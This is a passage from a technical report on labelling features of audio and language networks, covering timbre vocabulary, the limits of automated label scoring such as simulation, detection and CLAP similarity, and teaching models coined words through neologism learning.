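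A smaller set of words can roughly preserve how sounds are arranged by similarity. In *Revisiting the Luminance-Texture-Mass Model for Musical Timbre Semantics*, Zacharakis and Pastiadis (2016) had 32 musically trained listeners rate 24 instrument tones on six qualities, two for each of the model's dimensions: brilliance and depth, roundness and warmth, and fullness and richness. They describe these ratings as "fair" at predicting the arrangement derived from judgements of how different the tones sounded.

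The perceptual maps are an imperfect standard, however. They show the dimensions that many sounds share, so they can miss a quality that belongs to one instrument. Saitis and Weinzierl give the example of the hollowness of clarinet notes, which classic maps did not account for. The adjective "hollow" also dropped out of the Greek analysis, so both methods can miss this quality even though English has a word for it. The maps are also inconsistent between studies, according to a comparison cited in *Towards the comparability and generality of timbre space studies* (Siddiq, Reuter and colleagues, 2015).

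### Differences that people hear but cannot remember

In *Language, Music, and Mind* (1993), the philosopher Diana Raffman argues that people can hear finer differences than they can remember or name, so some differences may have no words. Reviewing the book, London (1994) explains that it distinguishes several ways in which musical knowledge may be ineffable, or impossible to put into words. For example, listeners may be unable to report how they have mentally organised a piece. The central case is nuance, which Raffman develops with examples from pitch.

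Experienced listeners have a mental category for each note of the scale. They can hear that one violinist's A is slightly higher than another's, although both belong to the category A. A day later, they may remember hearing an A but not exactly how high it was. To recognise that exact pitch again, they would need a stored category as narrow as the differences they can hear. Raffman holds that people lack categories this fine, so they cannot reliably tell whether a new sound is the same nuance as before and therefore cannot name it consistently.

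If Raffman is right, the problem is limited memory rather than a lack of words. People could invent a word for every nuance and still not remember which word went with which nuance. They would do much better at comparing two sounds side by side, because that requires no stored category.

One objection to Raffman's argument is that a nuance can have a technical name, such as "443 Hz", which identifies a pitch exactly and lets anyone with a tuner find it. Raffman could reply that the number doesn't let a listener recognise the pitch by ear. That is true, but it matters less for a feature label, whose reader may have measuring equipment. The argument also depends on a limit that practice cannot remove, but it is unclear how far training can refine people's categories, and a piano tuner's limit is presumably different from a beginner's.

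Pitch has a standard set of categories, but timbre has only the names of sound sources. Fine differences in timbre may therefore be even harder to retain, though the argument about pitch does not prove this. In *Differential ineffability and the senses*, Levinson and Majid (2014) treat ineffability as a matter of degree, with some perceptions harder to put into words than others. This seems to fit unnamed features better than a strict division between what people can and cannot say. For example, the label "bell-like sounds that beat" conveys part of a feature's content but not the exact rate of beating.

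### How many features would share a description

If a label can use only luminance, texture and mass, with three levels of each (such as dark, medium and bright for luminance), there are $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ possible descriptions. Choosing one of them provides $\log_2 27$, or about 4.8 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half.

Suppose also that a network has 4,000 features to label, somewhat fewer than the MusicGen study had left after filtering. Singling out one of them requires $\log_2 4000$, or about 12 bits. If the features were spread evenly over the 27 descriptions, about 148 would share each one. In practice the spread would be uneven, and the most common descriptions would cover many more. McCann's 101 features labelled "plural nouns" are a real example of this.

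Adding levels to each dimension helps less than one might expect. Seven levels per dimension would produce 343 descriptions, each covering about 12 features. Giving every feature its own description would take 16 levels per dimension, and a reader would then have to tell brightness 11 from brightness 12.

Other kinds of words are more useful. Suppose that a label can also name one of 20 sources, such as a bell or a violin, and one of three patterns of change, such as a sudden attack, a steady tone or a slow swell:

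| What the label can express | Descriptions | Bits | Features per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dimensions, three levels each | 27 | 4.8 | 148 |
| The same, plus one of 20 sources | 540 | 9.1 | 7.4 |
| The same, plus one of three patterns of change | 1,620 | 10.7 | 2.5 |
| Twenty independent yes-or-no qualities | 1,048,576 | 20 | fewer than 1 |

Source words make the largest difference in the first three rows, which fits how untrained listeners tend to describe everyday sounds, by naming what made them. But the table overstates the value of source words because many combinations never occur. For example, few piccolos sound dark and heavy. Source words are also hardest to find for the features that most need a description, such as an electronic sound that resembles no known object.

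Twenty independent qualities would be more than enough, because even 12 yes-or-no answers give 4,096 combinations. This is the optimistic way to read Reymore and Huron's result. The qualities are not independent, however, and people do not agree on them perfectly. If a labeller and a reader give the same answer about a quality with probability $p$, and "yes" and "no" are equally common, the reader's own judgement of a sound provides

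$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about the labeller's answer. With perfect agreement this is one bit. With 90% agreement it is about 0.53, so twenty independent qualities provide 10.6 bits, which is already less than the 12 required. With 80% agreement they provide only 5.6 bits, barely more than three dimensions would provide if everyone agreed.

If two people often disagree about whether a sound is "hollow", overlapping words in the label, such as "woody" and "muted", can partly make up for the error. A long description may therefore be easier to use than a short one even when it adds few dimensions.

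The calculation is artificial because it assumes that labels contain only timbre words. A label like "Eastern European Folk Wind Music" also names a style and a family of instruments, which narrows the possibilities. Some uses also don't require a label to single out one feature in thousands. One of the 27 descriptions may be enough for someone who only wants to separate bright, harsh sounds from everything else. But when an unnamed feature has many similar neighbours, a few adjectives will usually fit the neighbours too, however carefully the labeller chooses them.

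### Features that form curves or regions

So far, this report has treated each feature as a single direction that needs a single description, but networks represent some things using several directions. For example, Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires two directions.

If the days of the week are evenly spaced in order around the circle, starting with Monday, the activity for a day along one of the two directions is $\cos(2\pi k/7)$, where $k$ is the number of days since Monday. The activity is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A labeller who saw only the strongest examples would label this direction "Monday". A reader of that label would not expect the activity for Sunday, and would not learn that the two directions together represent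 the day of the week.

People can describe the circle of days point by point because each day has a name. A continuously varying quality with no name is harder to describe. Suppose a music network represents how fast a note wavers, and an SAE divides the range from slow to fast among 12 features. A labeller that sees one feature at a time might well write "wavering tone" 12 times. Better labels would name the shared quality and give each feature's position in the range, such as "speed of wavering, about five times a second". But researchers would first have to discover that the 12 features belong together, which the examples for any one feature do not reveal.

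A region, where several qualities vary together, needs more than one such number. For example, Reymore (2020), in *Empirical approaches to timbre semantics as a foundation for musical analysis*, mapped how ratings of the oboe and the French horn change with pitch and loudness. Some changes were common to both, such as higher ratings for rumbling/low as the pitch fell, but much of the variation appeared specific to each instrument. Neither instrument has one fixed position on the 20 dimensions, so a single set of ratings cannot describe it fully.

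People who know the oboe can still use one word for the whole region because they have heard the instrument play high and low, softly and loudly. A new name for a region in a network could work the same way only for readers who had heard enough of its range, and ten clips of its most extreme sounds would give them a poor sense of that range.

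## Whether scoring a label reveals that it is wrong

Researchers usually have an AI model score feature labels, and a wrong label should get a low score. Most scoring methods automate the reader test by measuring how well the model can tell from the label when the feature is active. For audio features, researchers also use a method that takes less computation and measures how close a label's wording is to the sound of the feature's clips.

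### Predicting a feature's activity

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a method called simulation. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. To score a label, GPT-4 read the label and some texts, and estimated how active the neuron would be on each token (a word or part of a word). The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activity:

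$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the real activity on token $i$, $s_i$ is the estimate, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are their averages. The score is 1 if the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the activity, and around 0 if the label is no help.

Most neurons and SAE features are inactive on most texts, so a handful of random texts would usually contain nothing to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore used five texts with very strong activity and five random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show what this can miss. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "2000 and 2001". The error can lower the score only if "2001" turns up in a random text. If a share $q$ of all texts contain it, the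 chance that at least one of the five does is

$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q$$

With one such text in a thousand, the score misses the error about 99.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues checked 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had a language model list words the label covered and put them into sentences, to test whether the neuron activated. They also collected texts that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of the inputs its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the inputs that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

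Among these 300 neurons, higher simulation scores did not go with better results on the stricter test (the correlation was −0.1). This is weaker evidence against simulation than it seems, because all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range. The low average results on the stricter test are more worrying.

The stricter test also depends on knowing what a label covers. Huang and colleagues point out that "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000, and say that explanations "often need their own explanations". Listing everything that counts as "bell-like" would be much harder.

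One remedy is to use a large sample of only random texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores with this approach, although SAE features still did better than the alternatives. But simulation needs an estimate for every token, so large samples take a lot of computation.

### Sorting active examples from inactive ones

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the estimates with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model receives a label and a mix of texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the model predicts whether those are the words that activate the feature. They estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost about $590 using detection and $18,700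 using simulation one token at a time.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula for a widely used version of the detection score, which is simply the share of correct answers:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

For each of the $M$ texts, $y_m$ is 1 if the text activates the feature and 0 if it does not, $\hat{y}_m$ is the model's answer, and the bracket equals 1 when the two match.

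*Sparse Transformer* (2026) still uses this kind of score to evaluate a language model in which few neurons are active at a time. GPT-4o mini labelled 100 of the model's neurons, then used each label to sort 20 new texts, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. It sorted 86.6% correctly, compared with 56.5% for neurons in a small ordinary network and 50% expected from guessing. The score can therefore reveal a large difference between networks, but it is harder to detect that one particular label is wrong.

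Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings of how well 81 labels described particular texts, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is moderately good agreement, but human ratings, like the scores, can be high for a label that is too broad. Someone who sees the label "plural nouns" beside a text full of plural nouns will probably rate it highly, even if the feature responds only to plural nouns in scientific writing.

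Fuzzing did less well when van der Ben and colleagues reworded labels without changing their meaning. They again used the intraclass correlation, which should be near 1 if scores depend only on meaning. For detection it was 0.82 on one network and 0.93 on the other, but for fuzzing only 0.24 and 0.27. The studies used different networks, scorers and samples, which may explain why their fuzzing results differ. For now, a low fuzzing score could mean that a label is wrong or just that it is awkwardly worded.

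Detection is the most stable method overall, but when van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Researchers who pick out the "best-labelled" features after a single run may mostly be picking features that scored well by luck.

### A label that is too broad

Suppose a feature responds only to bells that beat, and a labeller calls it "bell sounds". A scorer with perfect hearing uses the label to sort 20 clips, ten that activate the feature and ten random ones that do not. The label fits all ten active clips, but if one of the random clips contains steady bells, the label fits that one too. The scorer then gets 19 out of 20 right, so the label scores 95%.

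If ten clips of steady bells replace the random clips, the scorer marks all 20 clips as matches and gets ten right, so the same label scores 50%, no better than guessing. If a share $b$ of the inactive clips contain steady bells, the expected score is $1 - b/2$. The label therefore scores higher against random clips when steady bells are rarer, averaging 99.5% if they occur in one clip in a hundred.

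This matters when someone uses the label to find clips that activate the feature. In a collection of 10,000 clips, 50 might activate the feature, while a tenth of the rest, 995, contain steady bells. A reader looking for "bell sounds" would pick out 1,045 clips, and fewer than 5% of them would activate the feature, even though the label scores 95% in the usual test.

Using steady bells as the inactive clips exposes this mistake but not others. Suppose that another tenth of the random clips contain different sounds that beat, such as two slightly mistuned guitar strings. The table shows the expected scores of three labels:

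| Label | Against random clips | Against steady bells | Against other beating sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| bell sounds | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| beating sounds | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| beating bell sounds | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Against random clips, the correct label beats "bell sounds" by only one clip in 20, and often by none. In about 35% of draws, the ten random clips include no steady bells, so "bell sounds" gets a perfect score.

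Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 scoring methods detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. Their example of a label that is too broad is "animal" for a neuron that responds to pets. To imitate this, they added random inputs to a correct label until it covered twice as many as before, then checked whether the score fell noticeably. They also removed half of the inputs that a correct label covered, to imitate a label that is too narrow. Only five methods passed both tests.

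Balanced accuracy was one measure that failed. It is in effect what a scorer measures when it sorts equal numbers of active and inactive examples. When the label became too broad, the score fell for only 54% of neurons. Correlation passed on ordinary samples but failed on the mix that simulation uses, which combines the most strongly activating examples with random ones. The failures were worst for neurons that are rarely active, as most SAE features are.

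Intersection over union is one method that passed. It divides the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the feature by the number that do at least one of the two. In the collection of 10,000 clips, "bell sounds" scores $50/1045$, or about 0.05, and the correct label scores 1. The disadvantage is that the scorer has to judge a representative sample, which must be large if the feature is rarely active. If one clip in 200 activates the feature, the scorer needs about 2,000 clips to find ten active ones.

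Using similar texts that don't activate the feature takes fewer resources. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad, but random texts provide only weak evidence of that. The group tried taking inactive examples from features with similar directions, but had not fully dealt with similar features being active on the same text. In a human test of *SAEExplainer*, people read a label and chose between a text that activated the feature and a similar one that did not. Random examples are still common. For instance, *Semantic Regexes* (2025) used 50 active and 50 random texts per feature.

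Suitable examples are especially hard to find for an unnamed feature. Someone who has not noticed the beating has no reason to collect recordings of bells that don't beat. One could instead search for clips that sound as similar as possible to the top-activating examples but do not activate the feature. This search requires no words, but it needs a model whose similarity scores closely match people's judgments.

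### How close a label is to a sound

Language-audio embeddings such as CLAP can compare a label with a clip directly. The model turns the label into a list of numbers $t$ and the clip into a list $a$ of the same length, and the score is the cosine similarity

$$\frac{t \cdot a}{\|t\|\,\|a\|}$$

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It takes very little computing.

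Singh and colleagues scored their MusicGen labels this way, in addition to asking listeners. When they compared four versions of Gemini, the oldest version's labels got the highest CLAP scores. That version may have written the best labels, or its wording may have resembled the captions CLAP was trained on. It is unclear from the scores which explanation is right, and the researchers acknowledge significant limitations in using CLAP to score labels. They also found no clear threshold above which a label is good enough.

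In *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?*, Deng, Pardo and Pappas (2026) examine whether CLAP can match timbre words to sounds at all. They tested two versions of CLAP (MS-CLAP and LAION-CLAP) and two other embeddings, MuQ-MuLan and OpenFLAM. The human data came from an earlier study in which 34 musically trained listeners rated recordings of 37 Chinese and 24 Western instruments on 16 descriptors, including bright, dark and raspy.

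For each descriptor, Deng and colleagues correlated the listeners' average ratings of the 61 instruments with the similarities that the embedding gave. They then averaged over the descriptors:

| Embedding | Mean correlation per descriptor | Descriptors with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 0.117 | 12 of 16 |
| MS-CLAP | 0.027 | 7 of 16 |
| OpenFLAM | 0.021 | 7 of 16 |
| MuQ-MuLan | −0.011 | 7 of 16 |

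Even the best correlation, 0.117, is very low. If the values follow a bell curve, LAION-CLAP would put two random instruments in the same order as the listeners about 54% of the time. Disagreement among the listeners cannot account for this. Even if any two of them correlated at only 0.10, a perfect embedding would correlate at about 0.89 with the average of 34 listeners.

A labeller choosing a word for a given sound needs a slightly different ability. It must judge which of the 16 descriptors best fit one instrument. Deng and colleagues also tested this. LAION-CLAP's mean correlation was 0.162 for the Chinese instruments and 0.027 for the Western ones. OpenFLAM did better on the Western instruments, with positive correlations for 18 of the 24, but no embedding matched the listeners closely overall.

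The recordings also differed in pitch, loudness and recording conditions, which may have made the test harder. Deng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they changed the sound themselves. An earlier project had asked the public for words that describe audio effects and the settings they associated with each word. Deng and colleagues took 20 words for equalisation, which makes some frequencies louder and others quieter, and 20 for reverberation, the lingering sound of a room. They applied each effect at five strengths to a guitar, a piano and a classical ensemble, and checked whether the sound moved closer to the word as the effect grew stronger.

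The embedding moved in the right direction in 78.3% of the 120 cases with MuQ-MuLan, 72.5% with LAION-CLAP, 71.7% with MS-CLAP and 52.5% with OpenFLAM. These results look much better than the correlations, but the standard is lower, since an embedding that moved at random would be right about half the time. It is also unclear whether the movement was specific to the word, because the embedding of a guitar with more reverberation may move closer to "church" and to several unrelated words.

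MuQ-MuLan moved in the right direction on all three sources for only 47.5% of the words. If its successes were randomly distributed across words and sources, we would expect $0.783^3$, or 48%. So a word that worked on the guitar was apparently no more likely than any other to work on the piano. At full strength, only 64.2% of the changed sounds were closer to the word than the original was, fewer than for either version of CLAP. In some cases the sound must have first moved away from the word and then only partly returned.

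Most of the embeddings also handled reverberation better than equalisation. LAION-CLAP moved in the right direction in 83.3% of cases for reverberation and 61.7% for equalisation. The most reliable words overall included "church", "echo" and "spacious", which describe a place or an event that captions are likely to mention. Equalisation changes the balance of frequencies, and "bright" and "warm" usually mean something much closer to that.

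### CLAP compares sounds better than it describes them

CLAP does much better when no words are involved. Tian, Lattner and Saitis (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings*, collected 2,614 human ratings of how similar two sounds are, covering 334 sounds from 21 datasets. One of their measures compares three sounds at a time. For example, if listeners found a clarinet closer to an oboe than to a trumpet, the model should also place it closer to the oboe. They left out comparisons in which listeners' ratings were nearly equal.

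Of all the representations Tian and colleagues tried, a "style embedding" taken from CLAP's inner layers matched the listeners best. It consists of the mean and spread of each quantity in those layers, ignoring where in the sound it occurred. It clearly did better than CLAP's ordinary output, which is what researchers compare with a label.

The two studies are therefore compatible. CLAP seems to retain much information about timbre internally, but its final output connects little of it to the right words. For unnamed features, this suggests using the style embedding to find inactive clips that sound like the active ones, rather than relying on CLAP's ordinary output to choose between descriptions. The similarity ratings came mostly from single notes by Western instruments, so this approach would need testing on the full musical clips that labellers hear.

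CLAP scores probably still catch gross errors, because CLAP models are good at recognising sources such as footsteps or a saxophone. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, a 2026 audit of seven audio models, offers some support. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues trained SAEs on the models and looked for the features that a classifier relied on to recognise known categories. In one version of CLAP, the evidence for a category came from about eight features on average, while in the models built for speech it came from larger and more mixed sets. CLAP therefore seems to represent known categories fairly compactly, but the difficult case is features that have no established name.

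CLAP would probably give "bell sounds" a high score for the beating bells because the clips contain bells. It might not score "beating bell sounds" any higher, since that depends on how well it connects the word "beating" with the pulsing, and the results for timbre words give little reason to expect that it does. A labelling procedure that keeps whichever label CLAP scores higher could therefore discard the better one.

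CLAP scores can also mislead when researchers compare whole layers. Singh and colleagues found higher scores in the later layers of MusicGen and took this to mean that features there are easier to identify. Those features may be clearer, but the later layers may also contain more features for instruments and styles, and fewer for qualities that captions leave out.

Scoring with captions may work better outside music. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the standard interpretability measures for SAEs on image models did not correlate with one another, but that an automated caption-based score matched people's judgements in a user study. People have established words for most things they see in pictures, so this result may not carry over to timbre.

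### High scores for networks that learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the learned numbers in language models that had between 70 million and 6.9 billion of them. They then trained SAEs on the randomised networks and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score the features. The fuzzing scores were often similar to those for the original networks. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that replaced each token's input with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

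The likely reason is that even a random network turns the same word into similar activity each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "stop" in a network that has learned nothing. The label "the word 'stop'" would be correct, and its high score would be justified. The experiment shows that a high average score is poor evidence that a network has learned interesting concepts, but it does not show that the labels were wrong.

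Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens in the trained networks, but generally still responded to only one or a few in the random networks. Single-word features are about the easiest to label, so having more of them can raise a network's average score even if the labels for its harder features are poor.

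This result has exceptions. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was larger for small models, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which scores clearly separated trained from random networks with a single layer. Paulo and colleagues also had some success with intervention scoring, which artificially activates a feature and measures how well a label predicts the effect on the network's output. These scores differed significantly between a trained SAE and a random one.

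But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later found much the same problem in the SAE itself. SAEs with some components fixed at random values had an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, so most of the score evidently did not depend on training those components.

Measuring how accurately a tool reproduces a network's activity can't replace scoring the labels. Batra and colleagues trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the activity of the next layer. The transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variation, yet in one speech model they revealed no between-layer connections that belonged to a single category. Across all the layers they examined, accuracy and the tendency of features to match a single category correlated at only 0.123. This comparison seems to count a feature as clear only if it matches a known category, so it might classify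 a consistent but unnamed feature as a failure.

### Separating a bad label from an incoherent feature

A label may score poorly because the feature responds to a jumble of unrelated things, or because it responds to something consistent that the labeller failed to describe. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, offer a way to tell these cases apart. In their test, a person or a model sees five short texts, four that activate the feature and one that does not, and picks the odd one out without having to say what the other four have in common.

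The researchers did the test themselves for 56 features of a small language model. They found the odd one out 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the examples were among the most active. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results correlated with theirs at 0.85, although it generally did somewhat worse. On 40 features, two people's results correlated at 0.87, but each person saw only three to five sets per feature.

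A version that used a small embedding model instead did much worse. Its results were close to chance except on the most active examples, and they correlated with the human results at only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose think the model responded to the general topic of a text and too little to the words that activated the feature.

Researchers can run this test alongside a normal label score. If people easily find the odd one out but the label scores near chance, the feature is coherent and the label is bad. If people cannot find it but the label scores well, the label may be a list of unrelated things, which a scorer can check one by one. A poor result on both suggests an incoherent feature, but does not prove it. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that made a language model produce words about reputation but had no simple pattern in its inputs. Its label scored only 0.6 on detection, though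 a description of its effect on the output would have been short and clear.

Paulo and Belrose question whether an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits into a few words. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively tell active examples from inactive ones. This definition is sensible for unnamed features, because filtering by label score would discard those that people can recognise but not describe. However, someone searching an index of features has no examples to start from, so a coherent feature without a usable label remains hard to find.

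The method is less informative about features that track a graded quality. Paulo and Belrose also tried sets of five texts that all activated the feature, with one at a different strength from the rest. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time, but found a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If the features measured a graded quality such as brightness, the two tasks should have been about equally hard. Weakly active examples may be so varied that a strong one does not stand out.

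The odd one out also has to be similar enough to the others. Paulo and Belrose took it from texts that activated other features, and most of those were probably about something else. Any listener would pick out a drum from four beating bells, even without noticing the beating, but to pick out a steady bell they would have to hear it. If listeners passed that test and readers of the label "bell sounds" still chose steady bells, the label would be missing something that people can hear.

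## Coining new words for features

If people can recognise what a feature's examples have in common but no existing label conveys it, researchers can coin a new word, or neologism. Hewitt and colleagues argue in their position paper that interpretability needs such words because people and machines have different concepts. Some machine concepts have no human counterpart, while others, like sentiment or high-quality code, look familiar but probably differ from the human versions. A familiar word makes the difference easy to miss, since researchers tend to want to find human-like concepts in networks and may stop looking once they have a word that roughly fits.

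### The "sentiment neuron"

The position paper's example is a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 in a network they had trained on Amazon reviews. The activity of this single neuron predicted fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and the researchers called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues don't consider this a bad label, but they would rather write $\text{sentiment}_M$, with M for machine, as a reminder that what the neuron detects probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways.

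Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained simple classifiers to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews using the network's activity. The classifier was right 88.5% of the time using the sentiment neuron alone, 91.8% using all the neurons, and 91.9% using all except the sentiment neuron. Random sets of 100 neurons usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone. So the neuron does track sentiment, but its name is misleading because other neurons carry that information too.

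They also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every text. Accuracy with all the neurons fell to 52.2%, presumably because the classifier now took nearly everything for praise. A person would not change their mind about a scathing review because of one stray word. The classifier used every neuron, so the test does not show how much the sentiment neuron itself contributed to the drop. But it does show the limits of a cautious name, since readers who saw the M would have known to expect a difference, but it took experiments to find one.

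### What makes a new word worth learning

Hewitt and colleagues think a new word has to have a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would almost never be used, while a word like "thing" is used constantly but conveys very little. Successful new words, such as "doomscroll", fall between these extremes.

The concept also has to be within the learner's reach, a condition called proximity after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's work on education. And the word should combine with others in ordinary sentences. If $\text{good}_M$ described answers that a model rates as good, and these matched human taste except for being too long, a user could ask for "$\text{good}_M$ answers but make them short".

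Many network features would fail at least one of these conditions. A feature that is active on one clip in ten thousand might not need its own word, and people may be unable to understand a feature that matches nothing they perceive, however well it is named. The bell-like sounds that beat seem a better candidate for a new word, because listeners can hear the beating and musicians might have reason to mention it again.

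### Teaching a new word to a model

Hewitt and colleagues also propose a way to teach new words to a language model, called neologism learning. It works as follows:

1. Researchers add a new token to the model's vocabulary. Like every other token, it has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The new embedding can start out as a copy of some unrelated word's.
2. They write prompts that contain the token, such as "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" followed by a request that uses the new word.
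3. They pair each prompt with a chosen answer, which shows what the word should mean, and a rejected answer, which does not.
4. They adjust the embedding, and nothing else, until the chosen answers become more likely.

The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves the word out.

The last step needs a precise goal. Write $\Delta_c$ for how much the log-probability of the chosen answer has changed since training began, and $\Delta_r$ for the same change in the rejected answer. In the version that Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) describe in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, training minimises

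$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta_c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.2. The first term shrinks as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. On its own, it would also shrink if both answers became less likely and the rejected one fell further, which could wreck the model's answers. The second term prevents this. If the chosen answer falls by 5 and the rejected one by 25, the two terms are 0.02 and 1.31. If the chosen answer rises by 5 and the rejected one falls by 15, the gap is the same, but the second term is only 0.31.

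The position paper reports three small experiments with Gemma. In the first, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits when asked in plain English, but met them much more often when the request used the new word.

The second word stood for variety. Hewitt and colleagues tested it by having Gemma repeatedly guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within 40 tries over 99% of the time. Gemma normally guessed 5 or 7 nearly every time, so its chance of finding the number within 100 tries was only about 20%, roughly the two-in-nine chance that the number was 5 or 7. Adding the new word to the prompt made its guesses much more varied.

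Both words communicate a human concept to a machine. Labelling a feature means communicating a machine's concept to humans, which only the third experiment attempted. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained $\text{good}_M$ on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for "extremely" $\text{good}_M$ answers, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" $\text{good}_M$ answers. The gap is modest, partly because Gemma gives almost everything a 4.

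The answers produced with this word suggest that Gemma rates rich language highly and refusals poorly, since the "good" tiramisu recipe was effusive and the "not good" answer was a refusal to give one. However, the researchers learned this by reading the answers. They could describe it in plain English, so the experiment did not involve a concept that people have no words for.

### Asking a model what its word means

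A model that has learned a word might be able to explain it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small version of Gemma seven new words for kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones, then asked it for synonyms and descriptions of each word. They tested each explanation by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word and measuring how far Gemma's answers moved from their usual character (0%) towards that of the training examples (100%).

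The new words averaged 92%, and long descriptions did nearly as well at 83%. The best single synonym averaged only 39%. Five of the seven words show what lies behind these averages:

| Answers the word stood for | Embedding started as | Some synonyms Gemma gave | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | accurate | statement, declaration, record | 98% | 98% | 86% |
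| Short | accurate | exact, precise, accurate | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattering | single | unmatched, unrivaled, unique | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | single | small, tiny, little | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Full of the word "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated | 103% | 32% | 5% |

Some of these synonyms make sense to people, such as "statement" for a one-sentence answer. Others don't, and many of those look like leftovers from the word that the embedding started as. "Solitary" and "lone" have nothing to do with overusing "like", but they are close to the starting word "single". "Exact" and "precise" are close to another starting word, "accurate", and asking for an "accurate" answer was enough by itself to move Gemma 27% of the way towards short answers. A synonym can therefore partly pass the test without revealing anything the model learned in training.

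In an earlier trial of the one-sentence word, Gemma's output offered "lack" as a synonym for the word, which it wrongly described as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models reliably but would puzzle a person.

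The long descriptions read better and have the right effect, but they can still be inaccurate. The training examples for wrong answers came from a request for "factually wrong, fatally flawed, or otherwise incorrect" ones, yet the description is an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters and avoid complete sentences. It scored 127%, meaning that Gemma's answers became even more wrong than the training examples, because gibberish is also wrong. Someone relying on this description would expect nonsense and might not recognise a fluent, mistaken answer as an example of the word.

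Gemma also had help from Gemini, which wrote each long description after reading Gemma's replies to twelve questions and could see how Gemma behaved in them. For the "like" word, the researchers suspect that Gemini noticed the habit itself ("I'm, like, responding this way, you know?") rather than any explanation of it. If so, the description would still be useful to an auditor, but it would be an outside observer's account of the behaviour rather than the model's explanation of its own word. The readers in all of these tests were models, so the scores do not show how well the explanations would work for people.

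Park and colleagues repeated the exercise with Mistral 7B, another open model, and a neutral starting word, "general". The model's synonyms for the new words were mostly sensible. It gave "brief" and "succinct" for a word for short answers, and "childlike" and "simple" for a word for answers suited to children. But when asked to describe the second word, the model sometimes made up words, including "Poornessily". The researchers suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word.

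### Combining existing words instead

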